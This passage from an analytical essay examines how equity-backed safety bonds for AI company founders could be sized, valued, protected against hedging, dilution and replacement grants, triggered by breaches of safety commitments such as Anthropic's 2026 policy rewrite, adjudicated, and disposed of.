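If q is 5%, the hypothetical founder needs to risk 44% instead of 36%, and she would expect to lose about $440 million even if she kept every promise. Dickens and colleagues point out that risk-averse workers would want higher pay for accepting a risk like this, and a founder would presumably want compensation too.

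### Why the largest possible stake may not be the best

Employers hardly ever ask for explicit performance bonds, and the reasons may also apply to AI companies, even though some of these calculations seem to favour having founders pledge everything they own. Dickens and colleagues doubt that such bonds are rare because workers lack cash, since employers could at least take whatever money new workers have. They suspect that ideas of fairness matter more. Managers don't like to impose a punishment that seems worse than the offence, and asking for a bond can signal distrust and damage morale.

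A very large stake could lower the chance of forfeiture. Suppose an arbitration panel thinks $8 billion is too much to forfeit over a skipped test that harmed nobody, and so becomes half as likely to find a breach. The probability p falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the required fraction doubles to 73%. If the founder raised her stake to that level, the panel might become even more reluctant to find a breach.

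A larger stake also gives more power to anyone who can trigger a forfeiture. Dickens and colleagues argue that sending the forfeited money to charity doesn't fully solve this problem, because an employer could still threaten to declare a breach unless the worker accepted lower pay.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models providers who back AI-produced expert work with a liability pledge. The pledge must be at least the value at stake divided by the chance of proving a failure. It can't exceed the capital a claimant could reach, or the multiple of the value at stake that courts will enforce. If courts enforce at most three times that value, the chance of proof must be at least one in three for a pledge to meet both limits. The hypothetical founder's stake is four times her gain, though a court would probably compare it with the harm to the public instead.

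### Comparing shares with a fixed cash bond

For a cash bond of C dollars, the condition is p × C ≥ a × G. Ignoring tax, the hypothetical founder would again need $8 billion. With cash, though, the ownership share doesn't cancel out, so a founder with 0.2% of the company would need only $800 million. A company that used cash bonds would have to set a different amount for each person and change it whenever that person's holding changed.

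The value of pledged shares rises with the gain from a breach, but only slightly. Suppose a breach raises the company's value by 20% instead of the 10% everyone expected. The founder gains $4 billion and now needs $16 billion at stake. The cash bond is still worth $8 billion and the pledged shares are worth $8.7 billion, so each is only about half of what is needed.

Unlike shares, cash keeps its value whatever happens to the company. Cash also suits people whose main reward for a breach isn't a higher share price, such as an executive hoping for promotion.

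For founders, the main drawback of posting cash is the tax on selling shares to raise it. Suppose tax takes 37% of the proceeds when the hypothetical founder sells shares. She could sell $5.7 billion of shares, pay $2.1 billion in tax and post the remaining $3.6 billion. That would be enough because she would own fewer shares and so gain less from the breach, and she would still owe tax on that gain when she sold. Putting 36% of her shares in escrow instead would generally avoid the $2.1 billion tax, and she would keep any growth in their value as long as she complied.

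### Whether forfeitable shares still reward a higher price

The condition already accounts for an obvious objection to using shares, which is that the founder benefits from every rise in the price until she loses them, including a rise that the breach itself causes. If the hypothetical founder pledges 36% and skips the test, she has a 75% chance of ending up with $22 billion and a 25% chance of $14 billion. The average is $20 billion, exactly what she would have had by complying. With a slightly larger stake, she would do worse on average than by complying, even though the share price went up.

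The objection is much stronger for dangerous conduct that the bond doesn't cover. The founder keeps the full reward for raising the share price through such conduct, such as running the promised test so hastily that it finds nothing. Ritter and Taylor describe the same problem with paying workers for measured output. Workers often find ways to improve the measurement without improving the output, and a strong incentive for one task can lead them to neglect others that are harder to measure. A bond tied to a list of tests might lead a company to move researchers from looking for unforeseen dangers to working on those tests.

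Founders could reduce this problem by owning fewer shares. If the hypothetical founder irrevocably gave away half of hers, she would still need to pledge 36% of the rest. But she would gain only half as much from anything that raised the share price, including risks that no bond covers, so she would have less financial reason to go against her conscience or endanger her reputation.

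## Valuation swings, dilution and other ways the stake changes size

A stake that is the right size when a founder signs the bond can be far too small two years later. The share price may have changed several-fold, the company will probably have issued new shares, and the founder or her employer may have taken steps to reduce the loss from forfeiture.

### Valuations since 2023

The table gives Anthropic's price per share and its total value. Figures for its private rounds come from Forge's *Anthropic stock*, with prices divided by ten because Anthropic split each share into ten in September 2026. From the listing onwards, the total value is "fully diluted", meaning it includes options and other shares that the company has not yet issued. OpenAI's figure for March 2026 comes from Your AI Reference (2026). WeWork, which rented out office space, is the example of a collapse.

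| Company | Date | Price per share | Company value |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | May 2023 | $1.12 | $4.55 billion |
| | October 2023 | $3.00 | $14.55 billion |
| | March 2024 | $3.00 | $18.4 billion |
| | March 2025 | $5.61 | $61.5 billion |
| | September 2025 | $14.10 | $183 billion |
| | February 2026 | $25.91 | $380 billion |
| | May 2026 | $58.90 | $965 billion |
| | November 2026, listing price | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion |
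| | November 25, 2026, low | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion |
| | December 3, 2026, close | $121.04 | $2.2 trillion |
| OpenAI | 2023 | – | $29 billion |
| | February 2024 | – | $80 billion |
| | October 2024 | – | $157 billion |
| | March 2025 | – | $300 billion |
| | October 2025 | – | $500 billion |
| | March 2026 | – | $852 billion |
| WeWork | January 2019 | – | $47 billion |
| | October 2019 | – | about $8 billion |
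| | November 2023 | – | bankrupt |

Growth in a company's value overstates what its shareholders gained, because part of the increase is money from new investors, who receive new shares for it. Between May 2023 and May 2026, Anthropic's value rose 212-fold but its share price rose only 52-fold. Between October 2023 and March 2024, its value rose by a quarter while its share price didn't change. Price per share is therefore the better measure of how much a pledged stake has grown. The OpenAI figures are company values only, so they probably exaggerate its early shareholders' gains too. OpenAI was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, before new money, in its latest round, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

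Anthropic's share price has also moved a lot within days. On November 19 it opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* gives a high of $115.10 that day and a low of $73.85 on November 25. The price then reached a high of $123.20 on December 3. If one of the founders had pledged a quarter of his roughly 240 million shares, the stake would have been worth $4.4 billion at the November 25 low and $7.3 billion at the December 3 close.

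新浪科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026) attributes these swings partly to the small number of shares that trade freely. That number will grow as lock-ups end, with up to 303 million more shares due on December 15, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day*. The financial firm Truist studied 32 of the largest listings and found that more than half fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

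### What the FTX estate missed by selling in 2024

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid $500 million for about 8% of Anthropic before going bankrupt in November 2022. In 2024, the lawyers who ran its estate sold the shares for roughly $1.34 billion to repay customers and other creditors. The first sale, of about two-thirds of the shares, brought in $884 million, and a second sale a few months later brought in about $450 million. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, counts only the first sale in the proceeds.

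The buyers paid $30 a share, so the estate must have sold about 44.5 million shares, or 445 million after the split. Those shares would have been worth $37 billion at the listing price and $54 billion on December 3. The estate had creditors waiting and could not have known how much the shares would later be worth. It still got back more than two and a half times what FTX had paid.

The sale shows how quickly a bond's dollar figure can go out of date. A founder who promised in mid-2024 to keep $1.34 billion at stake would have needed all 44.5 million of those shares. By December 2026, 2.5% of them would have been enough.

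### A number of shares, a dollar amount or a fraction

Suppose the founder from the earlier example, with 2% of a $100 billion company, owns 20 million of its 1 billion shares, at $100 each, and wants to put $500 million at stake. Her bond could specify 5 million shares, $500 million worth of shares, or a quarter of whatever she holds. All three are worth the same on the first day. The table shows what happens if the price then rises eightfold or falls by 80%.

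| | At $100 | At $800 | At $20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Her whole holding | $2 billion | $16 billion | $400 million |
| Bond of 5 million shares | $500 million | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Bond of $500 million | 5 million shares | 625,000 shares | 25 million shares, more than she owns |
| Bond of a quarter of her holding | $500 million | $4 billion | $100 million |

Both scenarios are plausible. Anthropic's share price rose more than eightfold between March 2024 and February 2026, and WeWork lost 83% of its value in nine months.

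The best way to fix the bond's size depends on how the gain from a breach changes with the company's value. If skipping a test always adds the same percentage to that value, the required fraction from the earlier calculation doesn't change, so a bond set as a number of shares or a fraction of her holding keeps working. Suppose instead that skipping the test adds $3 billion whatever the company's size, and that she has a 25% chance of forfeiting. She then needs to risk 1.5% of her holding when the company is worth $800 billion, 12% when it is worth $100 billion and 52% when it is worth $20 billion. In dollars, she needs to risk $240 million each time. A dollar bond therefore suits this case better, though after an 80% fall from $100 billion it would take more than half of her holding.

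A company in trouble may also gain more from cutting corners, since an early release could decide whether it survives. A bond set as a fixed number of shares could therefore lose value just when the company is more tempted to take risks.

Pledging a fixed number of shares and pledging a fixed fraction give the same results in the table, but they differ when the founder buys or sells. If she sells 10 million of her unpledged shares, a bond of 5 million shares stays the same size and covers half of what she has left. A bond of a quarter shrinks to 2.5 million shares, and the other 2.5 million leave escrow. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, sold 830,000 shares at an average of $90.60 on November 27, which reduced his directly owned shares by 29%, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%*. If he had pledged a quarter of his directly owned shares, the sale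 would have freed about 207,500 of them, worth about $19 million.

If the bond is a fixed fraction of a shareholder's holding, selling shares shrinks both the bond and her gain from a breach, so the bond may still deter her. But she could sell some shares now and be given new ones after the breach. The simplest protection is to put a fixed number of shares in the bond, add a set fraction of every later grant, and release none of them when she sells other shares.

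### Top-ups and releases

A dollar bond needs rules for adding and removing shares. The founder's agreement might require the escrow to hold at least $400 million and allow her to withdraw anything above $800 million. An agent would check the value every quarter, using the average price over the previous 90 trading days, and the founder would have 30 days to make up any shortfall.

If the price falls to $20, her 5 million escrowed shares are worth $100 million. To bring the escrow back to $400 million, she has to add her other 15 million shares, which are all she has left. At $100 a share, the same minimum took only 4 million shares. The price fall that creates the shortfall also shrinks the wealth she would use to fill it. If, like many founders, she has few other assets, she can't easily raise the money by selling them, and selling company shares for cash wouldn't help.

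Release rules can make this worse. Suppose the share price first rises to $800. The founder withdraws 4 million of her 5 million shares from escrow, leaving $800 million there, and sells them. The price then falls by 80%, to $160. The remaining million shares are worth $160 million, and she has to add another 1.5 million shares. If all 5 million shares had stayed in escrow, they would be worth $800 million and she would not need to add any.

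The agreement also has to say what happens if she can't make a top-up. If missing one counts as a breach, she forfeits shares because the market fell, even though the company kept its safety commitment. If missing one has no consequence, the minimum can't be enforced. A reasonable compromise is to bar her from selling any other shares until she has filled the gap, though this does nothing if her whole holding is already in escrow. It is safer to pledge more at the start and release any excess slowly, for example no more than a tenth of it each quarter.

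The averaging period also matters. A $5 billion bond would have needed 68 million shares at Anthropic's share price low on November 25, but only 41 million at the close on December 3. A founder who could choose the day of the test could have taken the other 27 million shares out of escrow.

### Valuing private shares between funding rounds

A company has no daily share price to average before it lists. People commonly use the price from the last funding round instead, but it can go out of date quickly. Anthropic held a tender offer in April 2026 at $25.91 a share, the price from its February round, and new investors paid $58.90 in May. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* names Amodei among the sellers in April.

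The share price from the last funding round can also overstate what a founder's shares are worth, because the new investors usually receive better rights than the founder has. Forge's records show that buyers in Anthropic's private rounds had a liquidation preference, so they would get their money back before ordinary shareholders, including the founders, if someone bought the company cheaply.

The company's board also sets a value for ordinary shares, mainly for tax and accounting. American companies usually hire an outside appraiser at least once a year, because employees can face tax penalties if their options have an exercise price below the shares' fair value. The board has a reason to prefer a low value, since it lets employees buy their shares for less. Protos worked out Anthropic's value for September 30, 2026 from a footnote in Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic had matched employees'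 donations with about 28 million shares and recorded an expense of $2 billion, or about $71.43 a share. That value included a discount because the shares did not yet trade on an exchange.

Prices on private trading platforms were higher. On October 9, Nasdaq Private Market indicated a price of $85.10 a share. Suppose a founder had 50 million shares in escrow and had to keep their value at or above $4 billion. She would owe a top-up if the shares were valued at the board's figure, for a total of $3.6 billion, but not if they were valued at the platform's price, for a total of $4.3 billion.

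Several people who influence these figures have an interest in the result. A founder on the board helps choose the appraiser and supplies the forecasts. Existing investors may welcome a high price in the next round because it lets them report a profit. Smalera cites a *Fortune* report that about half of Amazon's and Google's recent AI profit gains came from marking up their Anthropic shares. Prices on private platforms can depend on a handful of trades, and opinions of a company's value change fast even when no shares are traded. The Paypers reports that prospective buyers put Anthropic's value at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026 and that some were considering $1.1 trillion a month later.

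A bond that specifies a number of shares doesn't need a valuation. If the agreement has to test the stake's dollar value, the future recipient should choose the valuer, and the agreement should name the method before anyone knows which result it will favour.

### Dilution

Suppose the founder's company raises money three times, and each time the new investors receive 10% of the enlarged company. Everyone else keeps 90% of their previous percentage, so her 2% becomes 1.8%, then 1.62%, then

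2% × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.46%.

She still owns 20 million shares, but the company now has 1.37 billion instead of 1 billion.

This needn't make her poorer. In the first round the company sells 111 million shares at $100 each and receives $11.1 billion, so it is now worth $111.1 billion. Her 1.8% is still worth $2 billion. The fraction of her holding in escrow is also unchanged, and the fraction needed to deter her doesn't depend on how much of the company she owns. A fair funding round is therefore no reason to adjust a bond of 5 million shares.

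Dilution does cost her money when other people get shares for less than they are worth. In Anthropic's round of May 2026, new investors paid $589.01 a share before the split, but Forge also lists about 163 million shares issued at $20.93 or $50.48. These shares, about a tenth of the company, probably came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares on terms agreed earlier. The notes also explain most of the $80.7 billion pre-tax loss that Financial Express reports for the first half of 2026, because the amount Anthropic owed on them rose with its valuation. Mowshowitz advises readers of the prospectus to treat the notes as shares already. Investors who do so have allowed for this dilution in the price they pay, so the conversion itself shouldn't surprise them.

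Employee shares can also dilute a stake. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026) lists 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the listing, plus 1.77 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, 1.07 billion unvested stock units and 2.05 billion shares reserved for future grants. A founder with 240 million shares owns 1.8% of the outstanding shares but 1.3% of the total. This difference is also why The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) could value Anthropic at either $1.1 trillion or $1.5 trillion at the listing price. A bond defined by a percentage of the company or by the company's value has to specify which share count it uses.

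Some other terms need adjusting too:

- **Splits.** After a 10-for-1 split like Anthropic's, a bond of 5 million shares must become one of 50 million, or it loses 90% of its value overnight.
- **New grants.** If the founder receives 4 million more shares, a quarter of them should go into escrow as they vest.
- **The company's own pledge.** A promise to issue 50 million new shares after a breach would take 4.8% of each holder's stake when there are 1 billion shares, but only 3.5% after the three funding rounds. The promise should be a percentage of the shares that exist at the time.

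### Hedging and borrowing

Once a company lists its shares, the founder can protect against a fall in their price by buying puts, a kind of option that gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reports that traders exchanged almost 500,000 options contracts on Anthropic by noon on November 24, its fourth day of trading.

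Puts protect against a lower price but not against forfeiture. Suppose the founder has 5 million shares in escrow and 15 million outside, and the price falls from $100 to $70 when investors learn of a breach. She loses $450 million on the outside shares and forfeits the escrowed shares, which were worth $500 million before the fall. Puts at $100 on the 15 million outside shares would pay her $450 million, leaving the forfeiture uncovered. To cover both losses, she would need puts on almost 32 million shares, far more than she owns, and buying them while she knew about an undisclosed breach would almost certainly be insider trading.

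Ordinary hedging therefore cancels the market's penalty but leaves most of the bond's penalty in place. This is another reason to set the size of the stake without counting on a fall in the share price.

A private promise to repay her is much more dangerous. An investor who wants the model released early could agree to give her $500 million if she forfeits her shares, and the bond would then cost her nothing. The agreement should ban hedges and compensation from any source, require her to certify each year that she has neither, and send any compensation she does receive to the charity. Side deals would still be hard to detect, because a relative could hold the contract or the investor could overpay for a stake in her next company.

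Borrowing against the shares can similarly reduce what she stands to lose. Suppose a lender advances her $400 million against the 5 million escrowed shares and agrees to seek repayment only from those shares. If she forfeits them, she keeps the $400 million and the lender takes the loss, so a $500 million bond costs her only $100 million. A lender who trusts her to keep the commitment might accept that risk. The escrow agreement should void any claim on the escrowed shares, and the agent should refuse to recognise one.

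If she borrows against her other shares, a fall in the price could leave her without shares for a top-up. Suppose she borrows $300 million against the 15 million shares outside escrow, which are worth $1.5 billion. After an 80% fall they are worth only $300 million, and the lender will probably seize them before she can use them for a top-up. WeWork's founder, Adam Neumann, had a credit line of up to $500 million from three banks, secured on his shares. When the company's value collapsed in 2019, its largest investor, SoftBank, agreed to lend him the money to repay the banks as part of a deal in which he gave up control.

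The bond's terms could cap such loans at, say, a tenth of the value of her unpledged shares. But private banks also lend to very rich people without requiring specific collateral, and few founders would let an escrow agent inspect all their finances.

### Replacement grants and Musk's pay at Tesla

A company can undo a forfeiture by giving the pledgor new shares. Tesla is the best-known case of a board trying to replace equity that a chief executive had lost.

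In 2018 Tesla's shareholders approved a package of options for Elon Musk that depended on the company meeting ambitious targets, and it met them all. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled the package, worth about $56 billion, because Musk had too much influence over the directors who negotiated it and shareholders had received misleading information. Shareholders voted for it again that June, but in December the judge refused to restore it.

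In August 2025 Tesla's board awarded Musk 96 million new shares, worth about $29 billion before the $23.34 he would have to pay for each. The board said that keeping him was vital, and he had to stay in a senior post for two years to receive the shares. He would lose the award if the courts restored his 2018 options. In November shareholders approved another package, worth up to about $1 trillion if Tesla met further targets. In December the Delaware Supreme Court restored the 2018 options, holding that cancelling them all was the wrong remedy because it left Musk unpaid for six years of work.

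Musk hadn't broken a promise, and many shareholders thought he had earned the money, so Tesla's board had a better excuse for the new award than a board would have if its chief executive had skipped a safety test. But an AI company could also use the Tesla board's main argument, that it could not risk losing its chief executive. The board made the new award about eight months after the judge's second refusal.

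Replacing forfeited shares would also dilute other shareholders very little. If an Anthropic founder forfeited 60 million shares, the company could replace them with 3% of the shares it has reserved for future grants, and every other shareholder's stake would shrink by less than half a percent.

The company should therefore sign the bond and accept the ban on reimbursement described earlier. Because a board could describe a replacement as a retention award, the ban needs a numerical limit. For example, any equity the pledgor receives in the five years after a forfeiture above her average annual grant over the previous three years could go to the charity. Tesla's condition is a useful precedent for tying a new award to what happens to an old one. Money can still reach her in other ways, such as a higher salary, a generous consulting contract or a grant from a new employer who never signed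 the bond.

### Deals that move the people and technology elsewhere

A bond puts shares in one company at stake. If that company's founder, researchers and models move to another company, the commitment may still apply only to the original shares. Large technology companies have arranged such moves through licence-and-hire deals with start-ups.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly for a licence. In August 2024 Google hired Character.AI's founders and some of its researchers in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, much of which went to buy out shareholders. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, the maker of a coding tool, and to hire its chief executive and part of its research team. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf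 a few days later.

None of these companies is known to have had a safety bond, and nobody has shown that they made the deals to escape a safety commitment; avoiding a long merger review is a more likely motive. But a founder with $500 million in escrow could leave through the same kind of deal. Her new employer could then release the model without the promised test, and the panel would find no breach because her old company had released nothing. She would get her shares back when the bond expired. If the deal had made them worthless, her new employer could have paid her for the loss in advance.

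The agreement could treat such a deal as a special event. This might cover a case where the company licenses its main models to a firm that hires the pledgor, or that hires a third of the research staff within a year. The pledgor would then have to persuade the new employer to adopt the commitment in writing. If it refused, she would forfeit the escrowed shares and any payment received for them in the deal.

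A buyer could stay below the thresholds by hiring people in stages or licensing an older model. California law gives people wide freedom to change employers, and a judge might see the forfeiture as a penalty for leaving. The Delaware decisions on departing partners and managers would help in defending it. The term would also apply to a founder who left for good reasons, perhaps because she thought her company was becoming careless, so the panel should be able to waive it. The term would do little about researchers who resign as a group and start again with only what they know, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

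## Deciding that a commitment was broken and where the shares go

An arbitration panel can take a founder's shares only if the bond defines a breach clearly enough for the panel to recognise one. The trigger could be actual harm, a promised step the company skipped, or a weakening of its written commitments.

### Three draft clauses

A one-sentence clause of each kind might read:

- Harm: "The pledgor forfeits the escrowed shares if a model that the company built causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage."
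- Skipped step: "The pledgor forfeits the escrowed shares if the company releases a model before an evaluator listed in Schedule A has signed a report on every test in Schedule B."
- Weakening: "The pledgor forfeits the escrowed shares if the company removes or narrows any duty to delay training or release that its safety framework contained on the date of this agreement."

The harm clause covers dangers that nobody thought to test for, and a company can't satisfy it with a hasty test. But whether it applies depends largely on luck. Suppose a careful release has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 1% chance. Even if the shares kept their value afterwards, a pledge of 36% of a founder's holding would deter only shortcuts worth less than about 0.3% of the company's value. The panel would also have to trace the deaths to the model, which could take years if the model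 only advised the people who caused them.

A skipped step is easier to prove, because the evaluator either signed the report before the release or didn't. But companies also skip steps that hardly matter. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses from the first year of the company's safety policy. The company finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. Taking billions of dollars from a founder over a three-day delay would be far out of proportion. The missing techniques are more worrying, because a test that underestimates a model's abilities can lead to an unsafe release. A forfeiture clause should list the steps that matter and give the company a short time to correct other lapses.

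The weakening clause covers a company that removes a step from its policy instead of skipping it. Anyone can compare two published versions of a policy, so a breach is easy to prove and the stake can be smaller. If removing a step raises the company's value by 10%, the founder needs to risk about 10% of her holding when the chance of proof is 95%, compared with 36% when it is 25%.

### Applying the clauses to Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

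Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced this on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now has to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. In the first, it has a significant lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. In the second, all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing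 ahead", and a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

The harm clause would not have applied, since changing a document hurt nobody.

The skipped-step clause wouldn't have applied either, because it concerns tests before a release. A clause covering every promise in the policy would have given a claimant two arguments. One is that version 2.2 promised to publish changes before they took effect, but Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect. A lawyer could call that a breach, though a trivial one.

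The other argument is more serious. Under version 2.2, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. It had to act as if a model had reached that threshold unless it could show otherwise. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later the rewrite removed the threshold. A panel would have had to decide whether Anthropic had really shown that the model was below it, and billions of dollars would have depended on a judgement that the company's own experts found difficult.

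The weakening clause would almost certainly have applied. A founder's best defence would have been that the promise was always conditional, because a footnote in version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, agree that the promise was conditional, but their comparison of the two policies weakens this defence. The old policy started from strong safeguards and allowed exceptions, whereas the new one starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones only if competitors do or Anthropic has a clear lead.

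It is harder to say whether the founders would have deserved to forfeit anything. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund disliked the rewritten policy at first but came to see it more positively. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, promised regular reports on the overall risk from its models, and was more honest about what it would do under pressure. It also argued that the old policy had discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences were so burdensome. A bond would discourage such declarations further, since a founder who admitted a model was dangerous would have to accept a pause or forfeit her shares.

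A clause that penalised every weakening of a commitment would also discourage sensible revisions. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, and at that rate it would revise the policy about 13 times during a five-year bond. One change lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

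Attaching a dated copy of the commitments to the bond may work better. The company could then revise its policy freely, but the founder would forfeit her shares if the company later trained or released a model in a way that violated the attached copy. The founders would have lost no shares for the February rewrite itself, but could have lost many for a later failure to pause. Because such a failure is harder to prove than a change of wording, the bond could add a smaller forfeiture for removing a duty without the panel's approval. The panel should also decide whether a rival's behaviour justifies an exception, since the company would otherwise be judging its own excuse.

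### How few safety frameworks are precise enough

A panel would find very little to enforce in most companies' frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

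These scores cover much more than precision, and the study did not count how many commitments could trigger a forfeiture. But it found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major actions like pausing development, and no panel could find that a company had broken a promise to consider something. All of the companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity.

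Anthropic's old pause clause was unusually definite, but even that depended on "Effective Compute", which expresses a model's performance as the amount of computing power needed to match it. Anthropic called this an open research question and said it might replace the metric. A bond would have to set the formula in advance or name an outsider to do the measuring. Later wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is even less useful for a bond, because the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its formal commitments don't cover.

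The policy does contain some promises that anyone can check. For example, Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months, so outsiders could tell if one was missing. But a late report is much less dangerous than a missing safeguard, and the promises about safeguards tend to depend on the company's own judgement. Someone drafting a bond will therefore usually have to write new commitments instead of copying existing ones.

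### Who should decide

The main candidates differ in what they can see and in what they stand to gain or lose.

| Decider | Access to evidence | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| The board | Potentially everything, though executives prepare much of what it sees | Works with the pledgor and may own shares |
| An auditor | Internal documents, systems and staff, if a contract or law grants access | Usually depends on the company for its fee |
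| Arbitrators | What the parties produce and what the bond obliges the company to hand over | May want future appointments from the same parties |
| A regulator | Whatever its legal powers let it demand | Political pressure, and a temptation to use the threat of forfeiture for other purposes |

Keeping the decision inside the company could let the pledgor judge her own conduct, much as OpenAI decided whether departing employees had met its terms. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The officer is also in charge of carrying out and interpreting the policy. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent, and since April 2026 it has been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. It would be a plausible body to bring a claim.

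An auditor can establish the facts better, but may still miss a breach that the company hides well. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They say that the best current practice reaches only the lowest level and that the top two are not yet feasible.

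A company may also decide not to rehire an auditor whose report costs its chief executive $7 billion. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. The bond's terms could go further and require the founder to deposit the audit fees at the start and an outside body to choose the auditor. They could also exclude organisations with a financial interest in the company and people with close personal relationships there, as Anthropic's rules for external reviewers do.

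Arbitrators are used to weighing disputed evidence, but they have no inspectors, so the bond should require the company to give them the auditor's full report. It should also let them assume that any missing records would have hurt the company's case. The pledgor and the claimant could each choose one arbitrator, and an arbitration institution could choose the chair.

A private contract can't make a regulator hear a case, but it can use the results of cases the regulator brings, for example by accepting a court judgment against the company as proof of a breach. Companies often settle such cases without admitting wrongdoing, though, so a bond that relied on judgments alone might never be triggered. The most workable arrangement is for an auditor to establish the facts and arbitrators to decide whether those facts amount to a breach.

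### Illinois' SB 315 and the White House accord

Illinois' SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. It applies to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have expertise in AI safety and assess the company's internal controls as well as its compliance.

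The law would give a panel useful evidence. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The auditor's report must describe the company's compliance or non-compliance with the section on safety frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). Under a bond, a finding of non-compliance could be grounds for opening a case. But if a company skips a test just after an annual audit, the next audit may be almost a year away, which is another reason for the escrow to outlast the commitment.

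In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

Neither the law nor the accord makes anyone forfeit shares. In Illinois, only the state's attorney general can seek a fine, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft. Neither measure appears to stop a company from weakening its framework and then passing an audit against the weaker version.

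### Where the forfeited shares go

The simplest option is to cancel the shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares and cancels 5 that pledgors have forfeited. Someone who owns 10 of the remaining 95 now has 10.53% of the company instead of 10%. Every other remaining stake also grows by about 5.3%, and the company pays nothing. If the company is worth $1 trillion, $50 billion passes from the pledgors to the other shareholders.

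Some of those shareholders may have pushed for the breach, and they would also profit from the penalty. Cancellation also punishes pledgors less the more of the company they own. If they own 60% of it and forfeit 36% of their shares, their ownership falls only to 49%, because the total number of shares also shrinks. Their stake loses 18% of its value instead of 36%. If all shareholders forfeited the same fraction, nobody would lose anything. To penalise all its shareholders, a company has to issue new shares to an outsider, as in Coffee's equity fine.

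If the shares go to a charity, the pledgors lose the full amount and other shareholders' stakes stay the same. But the charity profits when the company grows. A charity that campaigns for AI safety might soften its criticism of a company if it owned $7 billion of the company's stock. Giving the shares to a public body creates a similar problem if that body's government also regulates the company.

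Selling the shares and giving away the cash avoids this, because the recipient never has an interest in the share price. The escrow agent could sell them over several months. If the price fell by 30% after the finding, shares previously worth $7.2 billion would raise only about $5 billion. The recipient would get less, but the deterrent would be no weaker, because the founder would lose the same shares. Selling shares in a private company requires a willing buyer and the company's consent, which the bond should secure at the start.

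### Why the recipient can't be the judge

If the company cancels forfeited shares, directors who own unpledged stock profit from a finding of breach. A director with 1% of a $1 trillion company would gain about $530 million if it canceled 5% of its shares.

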